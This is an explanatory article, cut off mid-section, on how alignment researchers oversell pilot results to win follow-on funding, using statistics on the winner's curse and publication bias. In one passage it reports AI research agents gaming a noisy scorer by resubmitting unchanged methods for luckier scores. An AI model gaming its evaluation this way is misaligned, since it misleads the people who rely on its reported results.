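# Overselling pilot results to win follow-on funding in AI alignment research

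## What pilot grants in alignment are for, and who reports on them

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, defines AI alignment research in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as the study of how to build and deploy AI systems that follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight and control. The institute also argues for doing this work early, since methods that work on today's models may not work on more capable ones. Philanthropists and governments fund much of this research, and they have to choose among research directions long before anyone can tell which will matter.

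A funder can pay for a pilot, a small, cheap project meant to show whether a research direction deserves more money. Pilots are sometimes called exploratory probes. If the pilot goes well, the same funder or another may make a follow-on grant, which is later and usually larger funding for the same people or the same direction. The people who ran the pilot usually write the report on it, and they often use that report to apply for the next grant, so they have reason to make an unclear result look promising. Overselling means presenting a result as more promising than the evidence supports, without fabricating data. Researchers may do this deliberately or because they have persuaded themselves. Few people have tried to measure overselling in alignment, and most of the relevant measurements come from medicine, social science and development aid.

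### Why a funder buys a pilot

Some research directions get little money because nobody on the funder's side knows them well. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, was still called Open Philanthropy when it issued its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research. The call listed 21 research areas, and the funder admitted that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew. It starred eight favourites and set a high bar for three others, one of which was entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligent systems. This preference is understandable, because an evaluator who does not know an area will struggle to tell a good proposal in it from a bad one, but it puts neglected directions at a disadvantage.

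EA Funds, a group of charitable funds that makes many small grants, says that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs at all, and that many institutional funders do not make grants that small. It expects most of its own early grants to produce little or nothing, and an occasional large success to make up for the rest. This approach is usually called hits-based giving.

Suppose a funder faces ten unfamiliar directions, of which one is worth pursuing, and a full project in any of them costs $1 million. Funding all ten to be sure of including the good one costs $10 million. Ten pilots at $50,000 each cost $500,000, so if the funder can identify the good direction from the reports, it spends $1.5 million in total. A pilot that ends in a clear "no" is therefore worth the money, because it helps the funder avoid a $1 million mistake. But the saving depends on the reports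 reflecting real differences between the directions. If all ten teams send in equally glowing reports, the funder has spent $500,000 and still doesn't know which direction to pursue.

### One grant from application to renewal

In July 2025, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund with partners from government, industry and philanthropy, and it has published the fund's rules. Not every project in it is a pilot, but its grants go through typical stages. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, an applicant first submits an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timeline, and 200 on the budget. The first round drew more than 800 applications, and UK AISI shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted applicant worked for about four weeks with a research sponsor, an expert who helps improve the proposal, before a panel independent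 of the sponsors assessed it. Sixty projects won funding.

The winner signs a funding agreement and starts work, ideally within two weeks. The grantee is paid monthly in arrears, and only after reporting against agreed milestones. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that monitoring typically includes a monthly call with the research sponsor. At the end, the grantee writes a final report on findings, deliverables and outcomes, and the Alignment Project team reviews it to check whether the grantee has met everything in the agreement. This review covers delivery, and a team can deliver every paper and piece of code it promised without settling whether the research direction is worth ten times the money.

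Funders differ in how they decide on further money after a pilot. A grantee who wants more from UK AISI must send a rationale, a budget and an impact assessment, with no guarantee of success. Schmidt Sciences, a science philanthropy, ties its money more closely to reporting. In the terms of a 2026 joint call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, it says it pays for large multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts. Funding for the later years depends directly on the progress the team reports each year towards the goals in its proposal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes past grantees apply again and warns them that the evaluators change from round to round.

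A renewal application is a request for a follow-on grant that cites the pilot's results, whatever the funder calls it. It draws on a self-report, which is an account of a project's results written or told by the people who ran it. Milestone reports, final reports and annual reports are all self-reports. So is much of what the sponsor hears in the monthly call, since the sponsor learns how the work is going largely from the grantee. A funder can often check these accounts, because the usual deliverables include papers and code, but may not do so.

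Developmental interpretability, or DevInterp, is one of the few pilots with a public record from first application to last report. It is an attempt to understand neural networks by studying how structure forms inside them during training. In 2023 its proponents applied on Manifund, a platform that publishes funding applications, for six months' support to assess whether the agenda was viable. They expected the evidence "to confirm that DevInterp is a viable research program". In February 2024 the team, now working as Timaeus, reported on its first four months. It now expected enough of the important structure to form in discrete stages for the approach to be viable, though it did not predict that all structure forms in the stages its theory defines.

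Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, the team's application for further money, opens by calling the 2023 research successful and stating that it validated the approach. "Validated" is a stronger word than "expected", but the team may have had new results by then that justified it, and nothing in the record points to bad faith. In Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026), the team openly states that it did not build a planned detector for backdoors (hidden triggers in a model) or do a planned project on jailbreaking (defeating a model's safeguards). It adds that someone else successfully completed a similar backdoor project. All four of these documents, including the candid ones, are the team's accounts of its own work.

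### Who pays, and how much

The Long-Term Future Fund was for years a well-known place to apply for a first small grant. From 2017 on, it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each on average. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* confirms that it no longer takes applications. In 2026 EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and began with about $1 million. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the old fund's former managers will distribute up to three-quarters of its remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding round expected to disburse $15 million to $25 million the first time it runs.

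Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving*, a page by MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises rounds in which evaluators recommend how a donor, chiefly the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, should give. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists awards totalling $34.33 million, including $276,000 for Timaeus, of which $206,000 depended on matching donations from elsewhere.

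Manifund also gives budgets to individual regrantors, who award grants at their own discretion. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows 22 of them making 331 grants worth $5.1 million in total. The Alignment Project's grants were much larger, averaging about £450,000 per project. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports more than £27 million in funding for over 60 projects.

| Funder | Size of a single grant | Position in late 2026 |
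|---|---|---|
| Manifund regrantors | about $50 to $200,000 since 2025 | Recent grants run to June 2026 |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | Typically under $150,000; rarely above $300,000 | Open all year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $15,950 to about $2 million in 2025 | $20 million to $40 million expected across the 2026 rounds |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners | Up to $300,000 for pilots and other exploratory work; $300,000 to $1 million for larger projects | Applications closed in August; decisions due in autumn |
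| UK AISI, Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | Closed; a similar programme unlikely in 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy | Typically $50,000 to $5 million in the 2025 technical call | That call has closed |

The ranges for Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund cover everything those funders support, including policy work and, in Manifund's case, a feature film. They are a guide to what an applicant might ask for, but only a rough guide to what alignment pilots cost.

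Even so, a team that starts with $25,000 and later wins a grant at the top of Coefficient Giving's 2025 range, $5 million, has multiplied its funding by 200. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a much larger grant. The sums may well grow. EA Funds cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending, at which point good uses for the money would be scarcer than the money itself. A promising pilot report would then be worth more to the team behind it. Such a report can also determine whether a small team's members keep their jobs. Timaeus, for example, wanted further funding partly to extend its reserves from six months to about a year.

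### Overselling, honest optimism and fraud

Researchers who propose a new direction generally believe in it, as funders would want, but that belief can turn into overselling when a pilot's results are ambiguous. In an invented example, a team with a $40,000 pilot built a probe, a small program that reads a language model's internal activity and flags when the model is lying. The team compared it with a simpler monitor that reads only the model's text. On five test tasks, the probe's accuracy was 11 points higher, 6 points higher, equal, equal, and 7 points lower. The average gain is 2 points, which chance alone could easily produce when results vary so widely between tasks. The result is therefore consistent with both a promising direction and an unpromising one.

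An honest optimist might report it like this:

> The probe beat the text monitor on two of five tasks, tied on two and lost on one. The average gain of two points could easily be chance. We still think a larger trial is worthwhile, because both wins came in long conversations, where we expected the text monitor to struggle. We give the idea one chance in three.

The same team could oversell it:

> Reading a model's internal activity exposes lies that text monitoring misses, with gains of up to 11 points. We are seeking $600,000 to apply the method to the most capable models.

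A fraudulent report would need numbers that the experiment never produced:

> The probe beat the text monitor on all five tasks, by an average of 9 points.

The optimist hopes for more than the data show, but the reader can see where the data stop and can discount the one-in-three figure as a guess. The oversold version misleads by making a general claim from the one task on which the probe did gain 11 points, without mentioning the other four. Every number in it is true, so an audit of the raw data would find no forgery.

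The test does not depend on the team's state of mind. After four months on the project, its members may have sincerely concluded that the long conversations were the only tasks that ever mattered, but they would still be promising more than the evidence supports, and the funder would be just as badly informed. Leaving out intent also makes the definition usable, because a reader with all five results can judge the report without guessing at anyone's motives.

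### Where the signal can go wrong

A pilot's result can be too high even when the team reports every number and words each sentence carefully, because the experiment itself can distort it. With only five tasks, luck can affect the result a lot, and the team chooses the tasks, the models and the monitor to compare against. Almost any probe would look good compared with a weak text monitor.

Next the team chooses what to report. It can move the three disappointing tasks to an appendix or leave them out. If all five tasks had shown no effect, the team might never have written up the pilot, and another funder considering the same idea would not learn that anyone had tried it.

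The wording can then change how the remaining facts come across. "Exposes lies" is a broader claim than "exposed more lies on two tasks", and "up to 11 points" gives the best result where a reader expects the typical one. This kind of emphasis, which makes a weak or null result look favourable, is called spin.

Finally, the team does not control how the funder reads its results. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy told applicants that for small grants it could probably decide from written information and a short video call. At funders whose evaluators change between rounds, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the person who reads a renewal application may never have seen what the team set out to show. An evaluator comparing twenty applications will be drawn to the one with the biggest gain, which is also the one most likely to have benefited from luck.

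## Why small pilots overstate effects even when reported honestly

A result picked because it looked best tends to overstate the true effect, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. It follows from arithmetic, so it applies to alignment pilots as much as to drug trials. Its size depends on how noisy the pilots are and how many results the evaluator or the team chose from.

### When only clear successes count

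Suppose a new training method truly raises a model's score on a 100-point safety test by 2 points. In the pilot, the trained and untrained models each answer a separate set of about 310 pass-or-fail questions, and each passes roughly half. The measured gain has a standard error of about 4 points, so if many teams repeated the pilot with fresh questions, about two-thirds would get a result within 4 points of the true gain.

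Researchers usually call a gain statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, which here means 7.84 points. If 1,000 teams ran this pilot, about 72 of them (7%) would reach that threshold, and their results would average 9.6 points, nearly five times the true gain. The other 928 would average about 1.4 points. All 1,000 results average the correct 2 points, and nobody has misreported anything. But every significant result overstates the true gain, because it must be at least 7.84 points. As *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) explains, the exaggeration comes from focusing only on the significant results, and it occurs even when the sampling is sound.

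Honest error bars don't solve the problem. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that it contains the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Among the 72 successful pilots, only about 65% of the intervals would contain the true value of 2. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that this shortfall always appears among significant results when a study's power is 50% or less. Power is the probability that a study will reach significance, given the true effect, and in this example it is about 7%. They also proved that the exaggeration, as a proportion of the true effect, shrinks as power rises. More data therefore helps a great deal:

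| Questions per model | Standard error | Bar for significance | Pilots that clear it | Their average result (truth: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 310 | 4 points | 7.84 | 7% | 9.6 |
| about 1,250 | 2 points | 3.92 | 17% | 5.0 |
| about 5,000 | 1 point | 1.96 | 52% | 2.8 |

Using a looser standard than statistical significance reduces the overstatement less than a funder might hope. If any gain above 4 points in the smallest pilot counts as promising, 31% of teams meet the standard, and their results still average 6.6 points.

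A statistically significant result in a tiny study doesn't show that the effect is strong. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) discusses the fallacy of assuming it does, known as "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger". In the safety test example, suppose a second method has a true gain of 6 points, three times that of the first. With a standard error of 4, about 32% of its pilots would show a statistically significant gain, and those gains would average 10.4 points. The average for the first method's successful pilots is 9.6 points, so a funder who reads only successful reports would see little difference between the methods. The success rates, 7% and 32%, distinguish them far more clearly, but the funder can see those rates only if teams also report their failures.

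The inflated estimate can also make the next experiment too small. Van Zwet and Cator point out that researchers often use the estimate from a significant pilot to decide how large the next trial should be. The data a trial needs is proportional to the inverse square of the effect it is designed to detect, so a team that expected a gain of 9.6 points would collect about one twenty-third of the data needed to detect a gain of 2. If the team designed the trial to have an 80% chance of confirming the 9.6-point gain, its real chance of finding a significant gain would be about 8%. The funder might then drop a method that has a small real effect.

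### When a team reports its best variant

Most teams try several versions of an idea, varying the training settings, prompts or network layers, and go forward with whichever did best. This is ordinary engineering and usually the right choice, but it inflates the result even when there is no threshold to meet.

Suppose a team tests five variants in small pilots of the same kind, and none has any effect. Each variant's result has an expected value of zero and a standard error of 4 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the five results will average 1.163 standard errors above zero, or about 4.7 points. With thirty variants, the best would average about 8.2 points, which is above the threshold for statistical significance.

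Real variants usually share some of their errors, which reduces the effect. If the team compares all five variants with one measurement of the untrained model, a lucky or unlucky score for that model shifts all five results together. When half of the error variance comes from that shared score, the best of five averages 3.3 points instead of 4.7.

Readers can allow for this only if they know how many variants the team tried. A 4.7-point gain is unimpressive if it was the best of five variants, but the team could report the same experiment as "Our method gained 4.7 points" without mentioning the other four.

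### How much to discount a result

Statisticians correct for the winner's curse by shrinking the estimate, which means pulling it towards what one would have expected before the pilot. In the simplest version, the reader assumes that the true effects of similar methods follow a bell curve centred on zero, and that the pilot's errors follow a bell curve too. The best estimate is then:

> shrunken estimate = observed result × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

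The prior variance measures how much true effects vary between methods, and the error variance is the square of the pilot's standard error. If true effects typically lie within about 3 points of zero (a standard deviation of 3), the prior variance is 9. The pilot's error variance is 4 squared, or 16. The multiplier is therefore 9 ÷ (9 + 16), or 0.36, so a reported gain of 9.6 points shrinks to about 3.5. The 4.7 points from the best of five variants shrink to 1.7, which is still above zero because the reader can't know that all five variants were worthless.

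If the prior is right, the reader need not adjust further for how many results this one was chosen from. The prior already reflects how rarely a method gains 9 points, however the reader came to see the result. Van Zwet and Cator proved that as the bar for selection rises, the bias grows in the raw estimates but vanishes in the shrunken ones. They also found that, under these assumptions, raw results overstate the typical size of an effect, ignoring its direction, even before any selection. With the numbers above, the overstatement is two-thirds.

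The prior is hard to choose. With a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 3, the 9.6 would shrink to 1.9, and with 6 points it would shrink only to 6.6. A funder who practises hits-based giving could object that a bell curve is the wrong shape. If most directions achieve nothing and a few achieve an enormous amount, assuming a bell curve will shrink a real breakthrough far too much. That is a fair reason to use a different prior, but taking the raw number at face value would still be a mistake. Choosing a good prior for alignment would require a record of many pilots and of what happened when someone tested the same methods properly.

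Some funders already use rough discounts. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, multiplies its estimate of deworming's benefits by 0.13 because the original finding may not replicate, according to a summary of *The best cause will disappoint you*, a 2026 post by the pseudonymous blogger titotal.

### The funder's version of the curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same problem from the decision-maker's side. When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased.

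*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. When a decision-maker chooses the option with the highest estimate, that estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and the chosen option's true value is no higher than the best option's. The chosen option's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

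When ten options are equally good, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 1.54 standard errors. For a funder comparing ten pilots with a standard error of 4 points, that is about 6.2 points. The overstatement grows when teams also select which results to report. If ten teams each report the best of five variants, a funder who takes the top report is picking the best of fifty results. With independent errors and no true effects, that report would show an average gain of 9 points.

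The curse is worst when the options are equally good, because luck matters less when a funder can easily spot the best direction. But it shrinks slowly as the options' true values move further apart. In a published correction to their own figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) considered three options whose true values lie one standard error apart. The decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time, yet the expected disappointment, which is the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value, is still 0.54 standard errors. The original paper gave 0.22. Errors that all the pilots share, such as a common assumption, reduce the disappointment caused by choosing between them. But a shared flaw can still inflate every score, as when a model can do well on a safety test by refusing everything.

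The funder's decision may still be a good one, but the estimate of its value is too optimistic, as the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If all the pilots are equally noisy and the funder has the same prior for each, shrinking the results toward the prior mean leaves their order unchanged. The funder backs the same team but expects less from it, which matters when deciding whether to spend $1 million on a follow-on grant at all.

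When some pilots are noisier than others, correcting for the curse can also change which one looks best. Suppose one team reports a gain of 9 points with a standard error of 4, and another reports 6 points with a standard error of 1.5. Using the same prior as before, the 9 shrinks to 3.2 and the 6 only to 4.8, so the smaller, more precise result is the better bet. In titotal's simulation, speculative charities had the same spread of true effects as well-studied ones, but errors four times as large. A donor who picked the highest estimate chose a speculative charity 93% of the time, and would have saved nearly twice as many lives on average by ignoring the speculative ones. Neglected research directions are like the speculative charities in that the early evidence on them is usually thin. Alex Berger of Coefficient Giving commented on the post that the curse is an issue for his organisation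 too.

### Favourable conditions

Repeating an experiment corrects for luck, but not for conditions the team chose that inflate the effect, such as an easy setting, a lenient measure, or having the method's inventors run it. A result can therefore be accurate for the pilot and still too high for other conditions.

The most useful measurements of this come from public health. Beets, Weaver and colleagues (2020), in *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases*, found 39 pairs of childhood obesity studies, each made up of a pilot and a larger trial of the same or a similar programme, such as lessons on diet or exercise. They listed nine ways a pilot's conditions can be unrepresentative, recorded which occurred in each pair, and compared the change in effect size between pilot and trial. They measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome, a scale on which researchers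 conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Bias | What was different about the pilot | Pairs | Associated change in effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery agent | More expert people ran the programme | 19 | −0.325 |
| Duration | The programme was shorter | 15 | −0.342 |
| Implementation support | The people running it had more help | 13 | −0.346 |
| Outcome | It did not measure the later trial's main outcome | 6 | Not analysed |
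| Measurement | It used less reliable measures | 4 | −0.360 |
| Directional conclusion | The effect went the wrong way | 3 | No clear change |
| Target audience | The participants were unrepresentative or easier to help | 3 | No clear change |
| Intervention intensity | Contacts were longer or more frequent | 1 | Not analysed |
| Setting | It took place somewhere more convenient | 0 | Not analysed |

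In one pair of studies, a researcher specializing in physical education taught the pilot's lessons, and ordinary classroom teachers taught those in the larger trial. In another, the programme lasted four weeks in the pilot and seventeen in the larger trial. Losses of 0.33 to 0.36 in effect size are large enough to wipe out a small effect.

The effect size barely changed (−0.016) in the eight pairs where expert staff ran both the pilot and the larger trial, which supports the idea that the experts themselves made the difference. The biases also tended to occur in small studies, and 16 of the 19 pilots with delivery agent bias had 100 participants or fewer. Pilots funded by major health agencies had the biases about as often as pilots with smaller grants.

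The four losses can't be added together, because Beets and colleagues tested each bias separately and a single pilot could have several. Nobody assigned the conditions at random, so other differences between the pairs may explain part of the drop. The study also covers only pilots that led to a published larger trial. The exact figures will not transfer to alignment, but very similar conditions exist there. The people who invented an alignment method usually run its first test, choose the settings and notice when something has gone wrong, much as the specialist teacher did.

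The results of alignment pilots can also depend on the size of the model. Early tests tend to use small models because they are cheap to train. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examined how models respond to written reasoning that ends with a wrong answer. Models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) followed the wrong answer almost every time. A 14-billion-parameter model did so 30% of the time, and at 32 billion the rate was 1%. A team that tested only the small models could have honestly reported a near-universal weakness, even though it almost vanished in models a few times larger.

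The choice of tasks can matter just as much. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models. The agents normally had to improve scores on three to five tests at once. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes an experiment in which the agents worked on a single test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. The agents' best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection tests the agents had never seen, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and −11.9% on the other, where it made the model worse.

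### An alignment method that lost its gain

One method from 2026 went from a small pilot to a full-scale test within a single study. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker one's judgements. The problem is a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Scores run from 0, where the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, to 1, where it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23.

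One of the agents' best ideas scored 0.78. The method prompts the strong model several times to choose the better of two chat replies, varying the wording and showing the replies in both orders. It uses the answers to estimate when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong, and turns each of the teacher's labels into a probability. The strong model trains on those probabilities, and its improved judgements are used to make a new estimate. The method repeats this cycle twice.

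In the pilot, the strong model had 4 billion parameters and the teacher 0.5 billion, and the method recovered more than three-quarters of the gap. The team then tried the idea on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chat comparisons. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The pilot and the retest measured results on different scales, so nobody can calculate what fraction of the effect survived.

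The model, the data and the training system all changed at once, so the retest can't show that size alone caused the weaker result. Wen and colleagues found that the large model's own preferences between the replies were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. They suspect their way of asking for those preferences was too simple, and they did not try others. Luck may also have raised the original score. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and in an extreme case an agent trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the luckiest model and built the next one on it.

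The researchers reported the failed transfer themselves, so the pilot result was inflated but not oversold. The public accounts differ on which method the researchers retested. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes it as the agents' most effective method, which would be the one that scored 0.97. The technical report identifies it as the one that scored 0.78. The 0.97 method carried over to new tasks at the original scale, scoring 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding.

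Some early results hold up beyond the original experiment. When Chen and colleagues had their agents work on several tests at once, the leading method for each of the ten kinds of misbehaviour also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had worked on. The largest of those models had 14 billion parameters, so the evidence is encouraging but covers only a modest increase in scale.

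### More pilots to choose from

AI agents are making pilots much cheaper. The nine agents in the weak-to-strong study worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, less than the $25,000 that EA Funds cites as a typical make-or-break first grant. Chen and colleagues estimate that each of their agents cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. Their agents proposed 1,601 methods.

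A team with this kind of help can test 150 variants where it would once have tested five. If none of the variants has a true effect, and their errors are independent with a standard error of 4 points, the best of the 150 will show a gain of more than 10 points on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own comparison with human researchers has this problem, since the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 and is therefore biased upwards.

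They also checked whether top-ranked methods produced safer models than lower-ranked ones. For deception, they took methods from different places in the ranking and put the resulting models through an independent audit, in which an AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. Lower scores mean safer behaviour. The untrained model scored 7.5, the model trained with a middling method 5.4, and the model trained with the top-ranked method 5.7. The difference between the two trained models was well within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the top-ranked method did slightly better than the middling one, at 2.1 against 2.5. The winner's curse would produce this pattern, but the researchers offer other explanations, including that such small models can't become much safer.

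Some agents exploited the noise. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A human team that reruns a disappointing pilot until it gets a good result benefits from noise in the same way, perhaps without thinking of it as cheating.

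Because agents cost little to run, a team can also afford to retest a winning method on fresh questions. The new result avoids the winner's curse if the team reports it regardless of outcome, but it still comes from the same small model, the same kind of task and the people who invented the method.

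## Which pilots are never heard of

Lucky and unlucky results cancel out when averaged over enough pilots, but readers can't see every pilot because many leave no public record. Publication bias is researchers' tendency to publish favourable results more often than others. Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to be seen.

A funded team with a null result, meaning one that shows no clear effect, has less reason to write it up than a team with a positive result. If no follow-on grant arrives, the members take other jobs, and soon nobody has the time or the duty to write anything. A funder who becomes interested in the direction two years later hears only from teams still working on it. The first funder may have a final report on file, but other funders can't learn from it unless somebody publishes it.

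### How silence changes the success rate

Suppose funders pay for 20 pilots and 4 of them look good. Those 4 teams all publish reports, but only 4 of the other 16 do. A reader who finds these 8 reports concludes that half of such pilots succeed, when the true rate is 20%.

All eight reports may be perfectly accurate, and reading them more carefully would not reveal the error. Its size depends on how much more often the good pilots lead to a report:

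> odds of success a reader sees = true odds × (reporting rate for good pilots ÷ reporting rate for the rest)

In this example, 4 of the 20 pilots succeed. Successful teams always report their results and the others report theirs 25% of the time, so half of the reported pilots are successes. At the same reporting rates, a true success rate of 5% would look like 17%.

A funder who asks around instead of reading reports runs into survivorship bias. If the four good teams won follow-on grants and two of the other 16 found money elsewhere, then four of the six groups still working, or 67%, had a promising pilot. Some of the teams that broke up may have published careful reports, but a funder who has never heard of those teams won't look for their reports. AISafety.com's map of the field's organisations and projects helps somewhat. According to *Map of AI Safety v2*, it includes a "graveyard" of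 discontinued projects, so a funder can at least find out that they existed.

Unpublished pilots also make the winner's curse harder to detect. If 20 teams independently run the small safety-test pilot described earlier, each with a 7% chance of a significant result, there is a 78% chance that at least one team will get one. If the other teams publish nothing, a funder sees only one attempt, and it clearly succeeded.

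### What became of 23 early grants

For alignment itself, the main evidence is one small retrospective, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. Nuño Sempere (2021) checked what had become of grants from the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. By then, the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He assessed 23 grants worth $803,650 and left out five more, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

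| Sempere's judgement | Total funding | Share of funding | Number of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did better than expected | $178,500 | 22% | 6 |
| Did about as well as expected | $147,250 | 18% | 5 |
| Fell short of hopes | $80,000 | 10% | 3 |
| Failed | $110,000 | 13% | 3 |
| Too little information to judge | $287,900 | 36% | 6 |

Sempere briefly searched for each grantee on Google and the discussion sites LessWrong and the EA Forum, and contacted few people directly. He judged each grant against its own purpose. Some grants did not fund pilots, or even research. One grant of $39,000 went to Robert Miles for videos about alignment, and his average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Another, of $50,000, supported a community centre in Moscow, which Sempere assessed partly from its organiser's own report.

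The six grants with very little information were larger than the rest, averaging about $48,000 against $30,000. The success rate depends heavily on how they are counted. Without them, 11 of 17 grants (65%) did at least as well as expected. The figure drops to 48% if all six count as failures and rises to 74% if they all count as successes. Sempere spoke of a success rate of 30 to 40%, which he found disappointing at first but thought might reflect the right amount of risk for hits-based giving.

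At first he was also inclined to treat silence as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that some grantees had produced work but had not published it, or had put it where an outsider would struggle to find or interpret it. The six silent grants still probably did worse on average than the other 17, because a finished paper is easier to find than an abandoned project, but the retrospective can't show by how much. It is also very small, so each grant shifts its percentages by about four points, and it covers two early rounds of a single fund.

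Sempere wrote an assessment of each grant but shared that version only privately, including with some of the fund's managers. He reasoned that most grantees had taken worthwhile risks, and a negative public review could hurt them and might be wrong. That was considerate, but it means other funders can't learn from his work which projects disappointed.

Some grants never appear in public under a grantee's name. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 327 grants worth $12.16 million in the fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023. Fifty-two grantees, who received $1.41 million, had asked the fund not to report publicly on their grants. In the next report, *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues mention 13 grantees who made the same request and 25 who asked for anonymity. Their reasons may have been unrelated to results, but anyone repeating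 Sempere's search on these rounds would not know to look for these grantees.

### Fields with a complete list of studies

Measuring publication bias requires a list of every study, including those never reported. Social scientists have such a list for the survey experiments run by Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences, an American programme that selects the best proposals from researchers and runs them on representative samples of adults. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, traced 221 of these experiments from 2002 to 2012. They searched for papers, then emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they had found none. They called a result strong if the tests supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, and null if all or most of the hypotheses went unsupported.

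| Result | Experiments | No write-up | Write-up but no publication | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) |
| Null | 48 | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) |

Experiments with null results made up 22% of the total but only 9% of those published. Most of this drop happened before any journal was involved. Once researchers had written a paper, journals published 59% of the null results and 64% of the strong ones, and the difference was not significant.

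Twenty-six researchers explained in detail why they had not written up a null result. Fifteen thought it had no chance of publication, though some of them found it interesting. Nine had moved on to other projects. The other two had gone on to publish papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. Readers of those two papers would not know that a better study had failed to support the hypothesis.

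The programme resembles a pilot fund in some ways, since reviewers choose the proposals and someone else pays for the data. But it requires samples large enough to detect a plausible effect, so its null results are more informative than those of most alignment pilots, and researchers still left two-thirds of them unwritten. Alignment researchers could therefore leave an even larger share unwritten. But they often publish informally on forums and blogs, which takes less work than a journal article, and nobody has the list of pilots needed to tell whether their share is larger or smaller.

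Some psychology studies are registered reports, meaning a journal reviewed the plan and committed to publishing the study before anyone knew the result. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

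However, registered reports and ordinary papers also differ in other ways. In an earlier version of the data, reported by Scheel (2019) in *Positive result rates in psychology*, 42 of 68 registered reports repeated previous work, while none of the ordinary papers did. Among the registered reports that tested something new, 54% supported the hypothesis, still far below the 96% for ordinary papers. *Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons with smaller gaps. In one, 64% of studies with a plan filed in advance had positive results, against 79% of studies without one. In the other, the figures were 48% and 66%.

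Unpublished results alone probably can't explain the largest of these gaps. If 54% of new hypotheses hold up, psychologists would have to publish the supported ones about 20 times as often as the others for 96% of published hypotheses to be supported. In the survey programme, researchers published strong results only about three times as often as null ones. A twofold difference would be enough to produce either of the smaller gaps. Researchers writing ordinary papers may choose safer hypotheses, but some of the remaining difference probably comes from how they analyse and describe the results they publish.

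### Why alignment researchers leave nulls unpublished

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher considered a registry where alignment researchers would file their plans in advance, linked to a journal that would publish the results whether positive or null. Several of the obstacles he lists are also fair reasons for not reporting a null result.

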